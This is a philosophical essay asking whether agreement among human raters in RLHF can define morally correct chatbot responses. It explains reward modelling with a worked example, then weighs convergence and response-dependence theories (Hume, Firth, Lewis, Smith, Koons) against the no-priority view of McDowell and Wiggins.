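# Can Agreement Among Human Raters Define the Morally Correct Response for Value Learning?

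## How human ratings become a training target

Value learning means training an AI system to act on human values by inferring them from human data, instead of having programmers write them down. The data may be people's choices, their demonstrations of a task, or their ratings of the system's answers. For chatbots, ratings are the usual source. Companies pay people to compare a chatbot's responses, including some to moral questions, and then train it to give more of the kind those people preferred. The technical literature also calls these raters annotators or labellers.

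When raters agree about a moral question, their agreement might be what makes an answer correct. It might instead be only a sign that the answer is correct, or a reasonable way of picking an answer when people differ. The mathematics of training is the same in each case, so choosing between these readings is a question for metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and what could make them true.

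Researchers turned to human data because values are hard to specify. Nate Soares called this task the value learning problem in a technical report, whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015). He argued that a machine does what its programmers wrote, which may match their intentions poorly. Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), drew hope from image recognition. A network can learn to distinguish cats from dogs from enough labelled pictures, so it might also learn the fuzzy concepts behind a user's intentions. But whether a photograph shows a cat doesn't depend on how someone labels it, and philosophers dispute whether any similarly independent fact makes a moral rating right or wrong.

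### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user learns that her sister's husband is unfaithful and asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister. Response A advises telling her, and Response B advises silence. A hundred raters compare the two, and 70 prefer A.

The standard method for training on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs and shifts towards those that earn more reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps: raters rank responses, and developers then aggregate the rankings, build a reward model from the result, and use that model's scores to train the chatbot.

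The first step discards some information. Many rating tools record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Lambert mentions in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that raters for early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Almost everyone then reduces the grades to a pair, with one response chosen and the other rejected. A rater who found A slightly better than B and a rater who found B appalling therefore contribute the same data.

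In the second step developers put the comparisons of many raters into one dataset, dissenters included. The third step fits a reward model to these pooled preferences. A reward model is a second model, trained to predict raters' judgments, and its output for any response is a single number, the reward r. What connects rewards to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

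P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other response's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an equivalent version that is perhaps easier to picture. Each response has a hidden positive strength, observed choices reflect those strengths noisily, and the probability of choosing A is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each strength to e raised to the power of the response's reward gives the formula above.

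Fitting means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Only the gap between the two rewards matters here, so call it d. The logarithm of the probability of 70 choices for A and 30 for B is

70 ln σ(d) + 30 ln(1 − σ(d))

and its slope with respect to d is 70 − 100σ(d). The slope reaches zero, and the fit is best, where σ(d) = 0.7. Solving for d gives

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

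This result follows from the usual training loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising that loss is the same as bringing the model's win probabilities as close as possible to the win rates in the human data. A real reward model fits one function to many prompts at once, so what it learns from other prompts can move the gap on this pair away from 0.85, the value the hundred comparisons alone would give.

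The fourth step trains the chatbot itself. In the version that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number τ, for drifting away from the initial model. The solution multiplies the initial odds of A against B by e^(d/τ). If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response and τ is 1, it ends up advising disclosure 70 per cent of the time, the same proportion as the raters. At τ = 0.5 the figure is 84 per cent. At τ = 0.1 the odds are more than 4,700 to 1, and practically every user in this position gets the same advice. Developers, not raters, choose τ, and they choose it for engineering reasons, yet a low value can turn a 70 per cent majority into something close to a rule.

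Developers fit the reward model to rank pairs of responses that raters have seen, but then use it to steer a chatbot that produces new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch can lead to poor behaviour. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Coyne argues that almost all his points about the role of raters apply to those methods too.

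### What the fitted gap measures

We can recover the 70 to 30 split from the reward gap of 0.85, but very little else. The gap would be the same if 700 of 1,000 raters had preferred A, or if both responses were bad and 70 of 100 raters thought A was less bad. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both changes no prediction, and no zero point separates acceptable advice from unacceptable advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the objective needs training data with pairs in the right order, not absolute scores.

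The scale has little to do with moral certainty. If all hundred raters had preferred A, no finite gap would fit best, and the fitting procedure would keep widening the gap until something else in the training stopped it. This would happen whether the raters were all rejecting cruelty or all choosing a friendlier opening line.

The raters' reasons are missing as well. Lambert lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface they used. Some of the 70 may have thought the sister had a right to know. Others may have liked A's warmth, or its confidence, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes a rater may reward even when the answer is wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more generally that rewards learned from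 human feedback usually have no explicit link to particular values or ethical principles.

The 30 who preferred B may have made a mistake, or they may equally have held a considered view that other people's marriages are not the user's business. The survey of RLHF describes Bradley–Terry as suited to a noisy or unreliable labeller, which fits the first explanation, but the arithmetic is the same under both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward model as an approximation to human preferences and not to the true reward, which nobody observes, and denies that pooled comparisons recover any neutral "human preference".

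None of this is an objection to reward modelling as engineering. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat reward models as something to optimise against, not as an accurate picture of human values. They quote Leike and colleagues' claim that the approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and conclude that whoever builds an application must specify its ethics and answer for whose preferences count. Lambert says in his lecture that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as for poems and tone of voice. There may or may not be a right answer about how to advise the sister. Inferring "A is the morally correct response" from "70 of 100 raters preferred A" requires a further premise that connects raters' verdicts with correctness.

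### A schema for correctness by agreement

The premise can take this form:

*A response is morally correct if and only if raters of kind S, in conditions C, would agree in approving it.*

A theory has to specify S and C. S might require raters who know something about families and have no stake in the case, and C might require time to think and a full account of the facts. The schema is modelled on the work of the philosopher Crispin Wright, as presented in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. Wright starts with what he calls a basic equation: a thing has some quality if and only if a subject judges, under certain conditions, that it does. For the colour red, the subject needs normal eyesight, attention and a grasp of the concept, and the conditions include good light and an unobstructed view. The restrictions are there because a colour-blind or inattentive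 person's judgment shouldn't count.

The hundred raters are far from an adequate test of the schema. They are an actual group, while the schema concerns what suitable raters *would* do. They may not belong to S, and a worker hurrying through a queue of comparisons is probably not in C. They also stated a preference between two responses, which is weaker than approving either one. Anyone using the schema also has to specify whether 70 per cent counts as agreement.

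Even a version with every blank filled in, and true in every case, would not define moral correctness. Roughly speaking, a ledger's total is correct if and only if careful accountants, with all the entries and enough time, would agree on it. But the entries determine the total, and the accountants agree because they have added properly. Explaining "correct total" as "total that accountants agree on" would get the order of explanation backwards, even though the two phrases pick out the same totals.

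Other cases plausibly run the opposite way. On Wright's account, competent judgments of colour made in normal conditions settle which things are red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he reaches the opposite verdict about shape. People who look carefully at a square surface will usually judge it square, but measuring its sides and angles overrules how it looks, so their judgments only track a shape it already had. An "if and only if" can link judgment and quality in both cases, even though the dependence runs in opposite directions. Wright calls this direction the "order of determination", though "order of explanation" is a plainer name. For ratings, the question is whether raters approve a response because it is correct, or whether it is correct because they approve it.

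Even a necessary link between two things doesn't settle which one explains the other. *Applications in the Philosophy of Religion* (2013), a handout from a Harvard metaphysics course, considers the claim that, *necessarily*, a thing is pious if and only if the gods love it. One can accept this claim and still ask whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them.

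### The Euthyphro question

That example goes back to Plato. In his dialogue *Euthyphro* (available in English from the Perseus digital library), Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant and is certain that this is the holy thing to do. Socrates asks what holiness is, and Euthyphro replies that it is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, presumably about right and wrong, since they could settle any dispute over numbers or weights by counting or weighing. An act that pleased Zeus and offended Cronus would then be both holy and unholy. So they amend the definition to say that the holy is what *all* the gods love, the unholy is what they all hate, and whatever divides them is neither or both. In the schema about raters, the word "agree" likewise limits the definition to cases where the raters are not divided.

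Socrates asks Euthyphro whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first. Socrates also gets him to agree that a thing is god-loved because the gods love it, just as a thing is carried because someone carries it. These answers are inconsistent if "holy" and "god-loved" are the same thing, so Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holiness without saying what holiness is.

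The argument is easy to overrate. In *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, Cohen reads it as a substitution test. If "pious" (his word for "holy") means "loved by the gods", one phrase should be able to replace the other in a statement of the gods' reasons. "They love it because it is pious" then becomes "they love it because they love it", which gives no reason. The definition therefore fails *if* the gods love pious acts because they are pious. Cohen doesn't think Socrates has shown that pious acts and god-loved acts are different acts, and he thinks Socrates could grant that they are the same. The argument also doesn't apply to gods who love without any reason, though their approval would be arbitrary.

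A third possibility is that the gods have reasons that don't mention piety. Cohen advises looking to those reasons for the definition, and he concludes more generally that if an authority's verdict on a moral concept is decisive and rests on rational grounds, nobody can define the concept by that verdict. This seems to go further than the argument allows. A rater who preferred A might have done so because A is the correct advice. In that case "correct" can't just mean "approved by raters like her", because her reason would then be empty. But she may say instead that the sister is making plans on a false belief and would want to know, which doesn't mention correctness. A defender of the schema could accept her reasons as good ones and still maintain that being correct consists in winning approval from people moved by reasons of this kind. Cohen would reply that the false belief and the sister's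 wishes already make the advice correct, and that the approval adds nothing. The substitution test alone doesn't show which of them is right.

People who appeal to "agreement among raters" tend to conflate three claims. The first is that agreement *constitutes* correctness, so that telling the sister is right because suitable raters would approve of it, as Euthyphro's definition would require. The second is that agreement is *evidence* of correctness. On this view, telling her is right or wrong on other grounds, and raters are fairly good at detecting which, so their verdicts deserve weight even though they could all be mistaken. The third is that agreement, or a majority where agreement fails, is a *fair way to decide* what the chatbot will say, and this claim needs no view about which response is correct. Coyne's account of raters distinguishes the last two. Raters who supply evidence give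 developers a reason through what they say, whereas raters with authority give one because of who they are, for instance a representative sample of the public, and they can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the right answer. He adds a more modest role, in which raters extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, and agreement shows only that the raters have understood what the designers want.

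The differences would show if another hundred raters, chosen and instructed in the same way, favored silence 70 to 30. Someone who thinks agreement constitutes correctness must find a fault in one of the panels or conclude that neither response was ever the correct one. Someone who treats ratings as evidence will say that the two results roughly cancel, and that neither vote changes what the user ought to do. Someone who only wanted a fair decision still has to settle the procedural question of whether the later vote replaces the earlier one or the two are added together and the tie broken in some other way.

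## The view that correctness is what suitable raters would agree on

According to the convergence view, a response is morally correct because suitable raters would converge on approving it. If so, telling the sister about her husband is good advice because these raters would approve of it, and they aren't detecting a moral fact that was already there. Philosophers call such theories response-dependent. In the schema for correctness by agreement, the raters' response (R) is approval, and the hard part is specifying the raters (S) and the conditions (C).

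A convergence theorist can't define suitable raters as the ones who get moral questions right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* points out that a shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles, in perfect conditions for detecting them, would believe that it is. We could write a sentence like this for any property, even one that has nothing to do with us, because the description of the detectors already assumes the property they detect. Defining suitable raters by their moral accuracy would likewise assume the correctness that their agreement is supposed to define. The theorist therefore has to describe them in some other way and then accept whatever they approve.

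### The case for the view

Suppose telling the sister really is the right thing to advise. If its rightness is a further fact, beyond the affair, the deception and the sister's own wishes, someone has to explain what kind of fact it is and how a rater could detect it. A convergence theorist needs only people, their responses and the circumstances they respond in, all of which psychologists already study. She can also explain why some moral standards are correct and others aren't, because on her view the correct ones are those people would endorse from the relevant point of view. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, goes further and asks what such varied acts as lying, hoarding, polluting, molesting and insulting could have in common apart from our disapproval. A utilitarian would answer that they all tend to leave people worse off, so Prinz's question challenges rival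 theories without refuting them.

The view also helps explain why morality matters to us. Michael Smith describes why this is hard to explain in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Moral judgments look like beliefs, since we argue about whether they are true. They also seem to move people. Someone who sincerely judges that she ought to tell her sister will normally feel some pull towards doing it. But a belief about how things are doesn't usually bring a desire with it, and on the psychology Smith takes from David Hume, nobody acts without a desire. If rightness were a fact like the age of a rock, she could recognise it and not care. The difficulty eases if her belief is about what she would favour once she saw the matter clearly, because failing to favour it now would put her at odds with herself.

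The convergence view also has a practical attraction for value learning. A developer cannot measure moral facts, but she can give raters more time or better information and record how their verdicts change. Suppose 70 of 100 raters favour disclosure after thirty seconds, 82 after reading the sister's side of the story, and 90 after a day's reflection. The trend gives her some idea of what the raters would eventually agree on, which the convergence view takes to be the correct answer. How useful this is depends on how demanding S and C are, since she can easily give raters an extra day but cannot hire a perfectly rational person.

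### Actual raters

In the least idealised version, S is the people who rated the response, or the public they represent, and C is the conditions they worked in. A developer has nothing to approximate, because the survey result is itself the target. But then the raters can't collectively be wrong. If a panel from a slaveholding society had approved of a response that helped an owner recapture a runaway slave, that response would have been correct. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts*, which defends a close link between morality and emotion, holds that any theory must allow for the judgment that whole periods were wrong to accept slavery. It adds that we might hesitate to say the same about their taste in art.

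There never was a consensus, because nobody asked the enslaved. If they had been on the panel, the raters would presumably have disagreed, and under the schema neither helping the owner nor refusing to help him would have been correct. Going by the majority doesn't solve the problem, since the enslaved would often have lost the vote.

A better reply is that the free members of the panel were not qualified to judge. Many had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, many profited from slavery, and few had tried to imagine living under it. We can describe each of these defects without saying that slavery is wrong. Most versions of the convergence view rely on removing such defects.

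### Idealised raters

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste*, a 1757 essay on judging literature and art, contains the classic list of what makes a judge suitable. His standard is the "joint verdict" of true judges, who have good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He sets this against the view that feelings can't be mistaken because they don't represent anything. On that view, a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as right as anyone else, which Hume finds as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife.

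Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a trace of leather and the other a trace of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the kinsmen detected what was in the barrel, but not that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Hume can support that second claim only by appealing to how good tasters respond.

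In the schema, S becomes people with Hume's five traits, and C becomes a calm mind, close attention and more than one reading. A developer could partly achieve this by planting small details in test cases (for example, that the user heard about the affair third-hand) and keeping the raters who notice them. She could also give raters practice, show them several responses side by side, and exclude anyone with a stake in the case. Hume insists that whether a person has the traits is a question of fact, open to evidence and argument. Freedom from prejudice is probably the hardest trait to check. Hume presumably didn't think of himself as prejudiced, yet in the same essay he calls the Qur'an a "wild and absurd performance" and assumes that a "peasant or Indian" would admire the coarsest painting.

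Hume also warns against taking agreement about moral words too seriously. Everyone praises prudence and honesty, partly because the words imply praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admire the virtues, yet Homer's prudent Ulysses lies freely, while in Fénelon's sequel Ulysses's son would rather face danger than tell a lie. Raters who agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind may not find out how much they differ until they reach a case like the sister's.

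Hume's account of true judges doesn't extend straightforwardly from art to morality. He thinks we look in vain for a standard when good judges differ because of temperament or the customs of their age and neither side is at fault. For example, a reader may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. But Hume allows no such latitude in morals. He says a poem that depicts vicious conduct without condemning it is deformed, and a man confident of his moral standard rightly refuses to bend it to please a writer. His judges therefore already hold a moral standard when they judge art, and the essay doesn't show how their verdicts could have established it.

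Roderick Firth took idealisation much further in a 1952 paper. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning roughly that she can imagine all those facts as vividly as if she perceived them. She is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. On Firth's account, calling an act wrong means that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. He limited her knowledge to non-moral facts because the account would be circular if she already knew which acts were wrong.

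S therefore becomes anyone with Firth's traits, and C needs little separate description because those traits already include being informed and calm. A developer could compile a dossier on the marriage, collect statements from everyone it affects, and recruit raters who have no connection with them. She could test the raters' consistency by presenting the case again with a brother and an unfaithful wife. But she couldn't tell how closely the raters resembled Firth's observer. People can try to be impartial, but nobody knows what it would be like to grasp every fact at once, so nobody can say how such an observer would advise the user. This makes the convergence view much less promising as a way to provide a measurable target.

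David Lewis's theory demands less knowledge. *Dispositional theories of value*, his contribution to a 1989 symposium (published online as Lewis, 2009), defines a value, roughly, as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. S is "we", which might mean the developer's own society or all of humanity, and the choice may change the result. Lewis didn't think his definition captured everything people mean by "value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought it was true in virtue of meaning only on some ways of making the ordinary concept precise.

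A developer who followed Lewis's account would ask raters to imagine living with the consequences of each response and then say which one they would *want* to prefer. A lonely user may prefer flattering replies and wish that he didn't, but an ordinary comparison of responses records only the preference. Lewis's approach seems feasible, and it might filter out some of the taste for warmth and confidence that ordinary comparisons pick up.

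Smith has the most ambitious version, because he doesn't restrict S to human beings. His symposium paper contrasts moral disagreement with disagreement about painting. If you prefer Pollock to Turner and I can't see why, we can leave it there, but if you deny that justice matters, I will ask for your reasons and offer mine. The search for reasons continues as long as we can imagine a rational creature we couldn't convince. His later book *The Moral Problem* (1994) builds a theory on this. Roughly, an act is right if all fully rational agents would want it done in the circumstances, where fully rational agents have the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires that has survived deliberation.

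In this version, S is every rational agent and C is full rationality. A developer might recruit raters whose starting points differ as much as possible, have them argue until nobody had anything new to say, and see whether they agreed. If they did, Cohen's complaint about Euthyphro's definition would apply with some force, because the arguments that persuaded everyone may be what makes the response correct, in which case the agreement adds nothing. In the symposium, Smith claims only that we *conceive* of moral requirements as requirements of reason, which leaves open whether there are any. If correctness requires all rational agents to converge and they wouldn't, nothing is morally correct.

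### Whether idealised raters would agree

David Sobel objected that Smith had given no good reason to expect convergence. A person who deliberates starts from the desires they already have, corrects those that depend on false beliefs, and tries to make the rest fit together. In the sister's case, one rater cares most about loyalty between sisters, and another about staying out of other people's marriages. Both could know all the relevant facts and have coherent desires, so it isn't clear what would bring them to agree. Smith drew some hope from the agreement that moral argument has already produced. But the people who reached it shared a human psychology and often much of their history, so their agreement is weak evidence about rational agents in general.

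Even if raters would converge under each way of idealising them, different ways might produce different answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who once took a view of this type as his best guess, raises this problem for a single person's values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist knows that it would do the same to her. She now regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would regard it as a revelation, so it is unclear whether her idealised self should have read it. An independent truth about value could settle which description was right, but on this kind of theory nothing is true about value until someone has chosen the idealisation.

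She might choose the procedure by her present attitudes, but these may conflict or be mistaken. If she appeals instead to what she would choose once idealised, she needs to know which idealisation to use. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it by the best procedure. The approval of the person who comes out of a procedure isn't enough to justify it, because successful brainwashing would win that approval too.

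Panels of raters have the same problem. Suppose nearly all of them would favour telling the sister after a week of private reflection, but nearly all would favour silence after a week of organised debate. Both procedures seem reasonable, and we couldn't work out which result to believe by learning more about the marriage. A developer could average the two results, but she would have to justify that procedure too.

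Carlsmith also considers a more relaxed attitude. Many useful concepts have vague edges, and almost none of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, however much else they disagreed about. A convergence theorist could therefore call a verdict correct only if every reasonable procedure supports it. This is probably the best form of the view, and I expect it would condemn torture for fun.

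It may well yield no verdict about the sister. Someone also has to specify which procedures count as reasonable, because a head injury can change what people value too.

### If our sentiments changed

Suppose that a change in human biology left everyone calm, consistent and well informed, but delighted by cruelty. Raters in that world would agree in approving of cruelty, yet hardly anyone thinks it would be right there. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* compares this case with the sweetness of brownies. Most people accept that brownies wouldn't be sweet if our taste were different, but they reject the parallel claim that torturing people for pleasure might not be wrong if our sentiments were different. The paper quotes Neil Levy on a similar distinction that children draw. They tend to think that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher permits it, but that hitting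 another child is wrong even if the teacher permits it.

The usual reply fixes the standard to the responses that people actually have. There are two ways to read the schema, taking a "world" to be a way things might have been:

- *Variable standard:* an act is wrong in a world if and only if raters in *that* world would condemn it in C.
- *Fixed standard:* an act is wrong in a world if and only if it has some natural feature such that *actual* raters would, in C, condemn acts with that feature.

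On the fixed standard, kicking a dog in the cruel world is still wrong, because it causes the same pain there and actual raters condemn causing that pain. The paper borrows an analogy from Stephen Yablo. We call things oval because they look egg-shaped to us, but eggs would still be oval if our eyesight changed. How things look to us determines which shape we call "oval", but whether something has that shape doesn't depend on how it looks to us.

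This gives the intuitive answer about cruelty, but the inhabitants of the cruel world can likewise fix *their* standard to *their* responses, and by that standard we are wrong. Lewis himself suspected that the move makes the worry harder to express without removing it. Smith uses an example from the siege of Leningrad to explain why the worry remains. The citizens loved their city because they had grown up there, and they had no grounds for disapproving of a Berliner who loved Berlin. If our concern for justice has only that kind of explanation, we have no better grounds for disapproving of people who lack it. We would also dislike our own unjust selves in other worlds, but that doesn't justify our disapproval, since those selves would dislike us in return.

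The convergence view has a second problem, which its defenders may not notice. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* accepts that, once we fix the standard, we feel that an act is wrong because it is wrong, and not the other way round. Raters' responses then determine which feature of acts the word "wrong" refers to, but they no longer make any act wrong. Defenders who accept this set out to show that agreement constitutes correctness, but they have conceded much of their opponents' position.

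A developer would also have to decide whose actual responses to use. People in a slaveholding society could have fixed the standard to their own responses in the same way. Unless C would have corrected their errors, a developer who fixes the standard to today's raters has no assurance that C will correct ours.

### Koons on emotions and dispositions

In *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (2003), the philosopher Jeremy Koons doubts that human feelings could determine moral truth at all. He begins by asking which feeling R is supposed to be. He describes an incident in which Chinese soldiers killed almost all the members of a Tibetan monastery. A surviving monk expressed sadness at the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger or bitterness, and none of these reactions seems inappropriate. Conversely, anger can be an appropriate response to incompetence,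 which needn't be immoral. Koons concludes that no emotion corresponds to wrongness. A list such as "anger or disgust or sadness" doesn't work either, because a permissible act can provoke any of them.

The best reply treats blame as a family of emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prinz holds that the emotion depends on what was done and who did it. A breach of the supposed natural order, for example, arouses disgust if someone else commits it and shame if you do. This accounts well for the variety of reactions to the massacre, but less well for anger at incompetence. A defender has to separate the anger that amounts to blame from the anger that doesn't, which is hard to do without mentioning wrongdoing.

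Raters, however, usually choose between responses or judge them rather than report emotions. Koons excludes theories based on judgments from his target because he finds them less worrying, since we can criticise a judgment as irrational more easily than a feeling. A convergence theorist could therefore let R be a considered judgment and avoid the problem with emotions. But, as Lewis saw, if valuing something is only believing something about it, the concept no longer explains why valuing is a *favourable* attitude. The theory would then lose some of its appeal as an account of why morality motivates us.

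Koons's other argument is harder to avoid. Convergence theorists tend to assume that people share dispositions that would lead them to the same verdicts if they were informed and free of distractions. Koons calls this "the myth of the innocent disposition", because upbringing and earlier moral commitments shape how each person would respond even in ideal conditions. A committed defender of animal rights would probably still condemn painless killing for food after learning all the facts about it, and someone else might not. Requiring raters to start with the *proper* commitments would be circular. Koons thinks that if we removed all their commitments, the remaining dispositions would be too crude to settle most moral questions. He makes this argument about feelings and desires, but upbringing also shapes considered judgments.

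A defender can answer that raters don't need to start out free of their upbringing's influence. It would be enough if long exposure to other people's arguments and experiences gradually wore that influence away, so that raters who began far apart ended up close together. Koons doesn't prove that this wouldn't happen, and his example about animals is a guess about a condition that no one has been in. But the defender is guessing too, and her guess assumes much more, since raters would have to converge on every question that she thinks has a correct answer. Koons himself holds that feelings can *indicate* what is right without *making* it right.

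### Suitable raters in non-moral terms

Convergence theorists have to describe S and C either in moral terms or without them. Requiring raters to be fair or decent invites the charge of circularity. To avoid that charge, theorists can instead require the traits that Hume, Firth and the others rely on: information, imagination, attention, consistency and the absence of a personal stake. But nothing in such a list guarantees that the raters will approve of the right things.

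The traits look safer than they are because we picture ordinary, fairly kind people acquiring them. Learning more about the sister's distress will influence a rater who minds it. A cruel rater could learn the same facts, imagine her distress just as vividly and enjoy it. He could do this consistently and with nothing to gain. Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal would probably exclude him, but only because most people aren't cruel. If most people were cruel, the same requirement would admit him and exclude kind raters.

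*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* faces the same limit. Its conditions require judges to be fully informed, reflective, mentally healthy, cognitively normal and unaffected by personal involvement, but the paper expresses doubt that such conditions could rule out approval of torture for fun. Ensuring that they did would require explicitly adding moral standards to them.

A convergence theorist can accept the risk and say that whatever suitable raters approved would be correct, though they would, as it happens, condemn cruelty. That prediction may be true of human beings as they are. But suppose a panel met all her conditions and agreed that the chatbot should help the user humiliate her sister for not noticing the affair. The theorist could check again for missing facts, haste or hidden interests. If she found none, she would have to call that response correct under her own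 theory.

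## The no-priority view of McDowell and Wiggins

The convergence theorist promised to set her conditions without using moral words, and the panel that wanted the chatbot to humiliate the sister met all of them. The philosophers John McDowell and David Wiggins think nobody should make that promise. We can say that the panel's approval was undeserved because it is cruel to humiliate someone for trusting her husband. McDowell and Wiggins accept the word "cruel" here because they doubt that anyone could say which responses deserve approval without such words.

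They also deny that cruelty is a fact we could recognise whatever our feelings were like. On their view, nobody could understand cruelty without some grasp of indignation, or understand indignation without some grasp of wrongs such as cruelty. McDowell calls this a no-priority view, because neither the property (cruelty) nor the response (indignation) can be understood before the other. Other philosophers call it sensibility theory, where a sensibility is a person's tendency to respond in certain ways to certain features of a situation.

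### A comparison with colour

McDowell compared values with colours in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), an essay about J. L. Mackie. Mackie thought that ordinary moral talk is systematically mistaken, because we speak of values as things we notice in the world, and the world contains none. McDowell agrees with Mackie about how moral experience seems to us. When a man mocks his wife's stammer in front of their guests, the cruelty seems to be in what he is doing. But McDowell thinks Mackie is wrong about what we must believe if we take that appearance at face value. Mackie models values on qualities like shape, which don't depend on how things look to anyone. A value of that kind would be very strange, since noticing it would have to move us to act.

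Colour is a more promising model because, as on Wright's account, we can't explain it without mentioning how things look to us. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, explain why colour is still independent of minds in another sense. It is a disposition, and an object has its dispositions even when nothing triggers them. A tomato is still red in a closed fridge, and the mockery would likewise be cruel if every guest were too drunk to notice. Few people conclude from colour's connection to how things look that tomatoes aren't really red, so cruelty's connection to human feelings doesn't show that nothing is really cruel.

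Ross and Turner stress that McDowell wanted only this limited point from the comparison. He says himself that it fails in other respects. A tomato *causes* people to see red, whereas an admirable act *merits* admiration, whether or not it causes any. If the tomato looks grey to someone, her eyes or the light must be unusual, but she hasn't reasoned badly and we can't argue her out of it. A guest who laughs at the stammer, however, may have a normal psychology and still be responding badly, and we can tell him why he shouldn't laugh. The woman can't help stammering, she is already embarrassed about it, and her husband knows both things.

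The 70 to 30 split shows what two pieces of advice caused a hundred raters to choose. A developer could also find out what the same raters would choose after a night's sleep and a fuller account of the marriage. She would then know more about the effects of the advice, but she still wouldn't know whether it merits approval.

### Two readings of "no priority"

Someone could accept that property and response come as a pair and still think the relation between them is causal. Jonathan Dancy's *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* distinguishes this causal theory from one based on merit. On the causal theory, a value is a disposition to elicit a certain response, and people respond to the object as something disposed to elicit just that response. On the merit theory, to have value is to merit a response. People who respond well respond as the object merits, and this is one instance of things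 being as they rationally ought to be.

Only the causal reading resembles the convergence view. If the cruelty of the mockery is its tendency to make people indignant, we learn about it by finding out how people would react. We then have to say which people and in what conditions, so we again have to fill in the blanks S and C in the schema for correctness by agreement. If the mockery merits indignation, every guest could be sober and fully informed, laugh at it, and be wrong. A perfectly good judge wouldn't laugh, but on this reading we call her a good judge because she responds as things merit, so her response doesn't explain why the mockery merits indignation.

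Elijah Millgram's objection to treating values as colours shows why this matters. In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, he points out that we can change a thing's colour by painting it, because paint changes how people see it. If values depended on responses in the same way, somebody could presumably change them too by changing how people respond. A chatbot's warm tone is a little like paint, since it can make callous advice please nearly everyone who reads it. On the causal reading, it is hard to say why this doesn't make the advice good. If value is a matter of merit, the tone has made the advice more popular without making it any better.

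But the appeal to merit may undermine part of McDowell's answer to Mackie. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds two interpretations of that answer. One vindicates the reality of values but doesn't answer Mackie's complaint that they would be peculiar things, while the other answers the complaint but puts their reality in doubt. The trouble probably comes from the difference between causing a response and meriting one. A tendency to provoke indignation isn't mysterious, but it seems to depend too much on who happens to be around. A fact about what everyone *ought* to feel doesn't depend on that, but it is close to what Mackie found peculiar.

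### Wiggins's pairs

Wiggins developed the idea of a pair most fully in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987). He imagines how evaluative words might have begun. Some things amuse people, others help or shock them, and people group these things under names. At first "funny" may mean little more than "makes us laugh". Then people disagree about particular cases and start giving reasons, so the word acquires standards. What people laugh at changes as those standards develop. They end up with pairs such as the funny and amusement, in which each side has shaped the other. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, quotes Wiggins's remark that we must treat psychological states and their objects as "equal and reciprocal partners".

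A child learning the pair of cruelty and indignation might use each to correct the other. She is furious when she sees a vet set a dog's broken leg, because the dog is yelping. Her father explains that the vet is hurting the dog in order to help it, and her anger fades. She has corrected her feeling by asking whether the act was really cruel, and has learned that causing pain isn't enough for cruelty. Two years later she joins in when her classmates fall silent every time a new girl sits down with them. It doesn't occur to her that this could be cruel, because nobody has touched the girl. When a teacher asks her to imagine a whole term of lunches like that, she begins to feel angry on the girl's behalf. She takes that feeling seriously and corrects her idea of cruelty, so that from then on she counts some silences as cruel.

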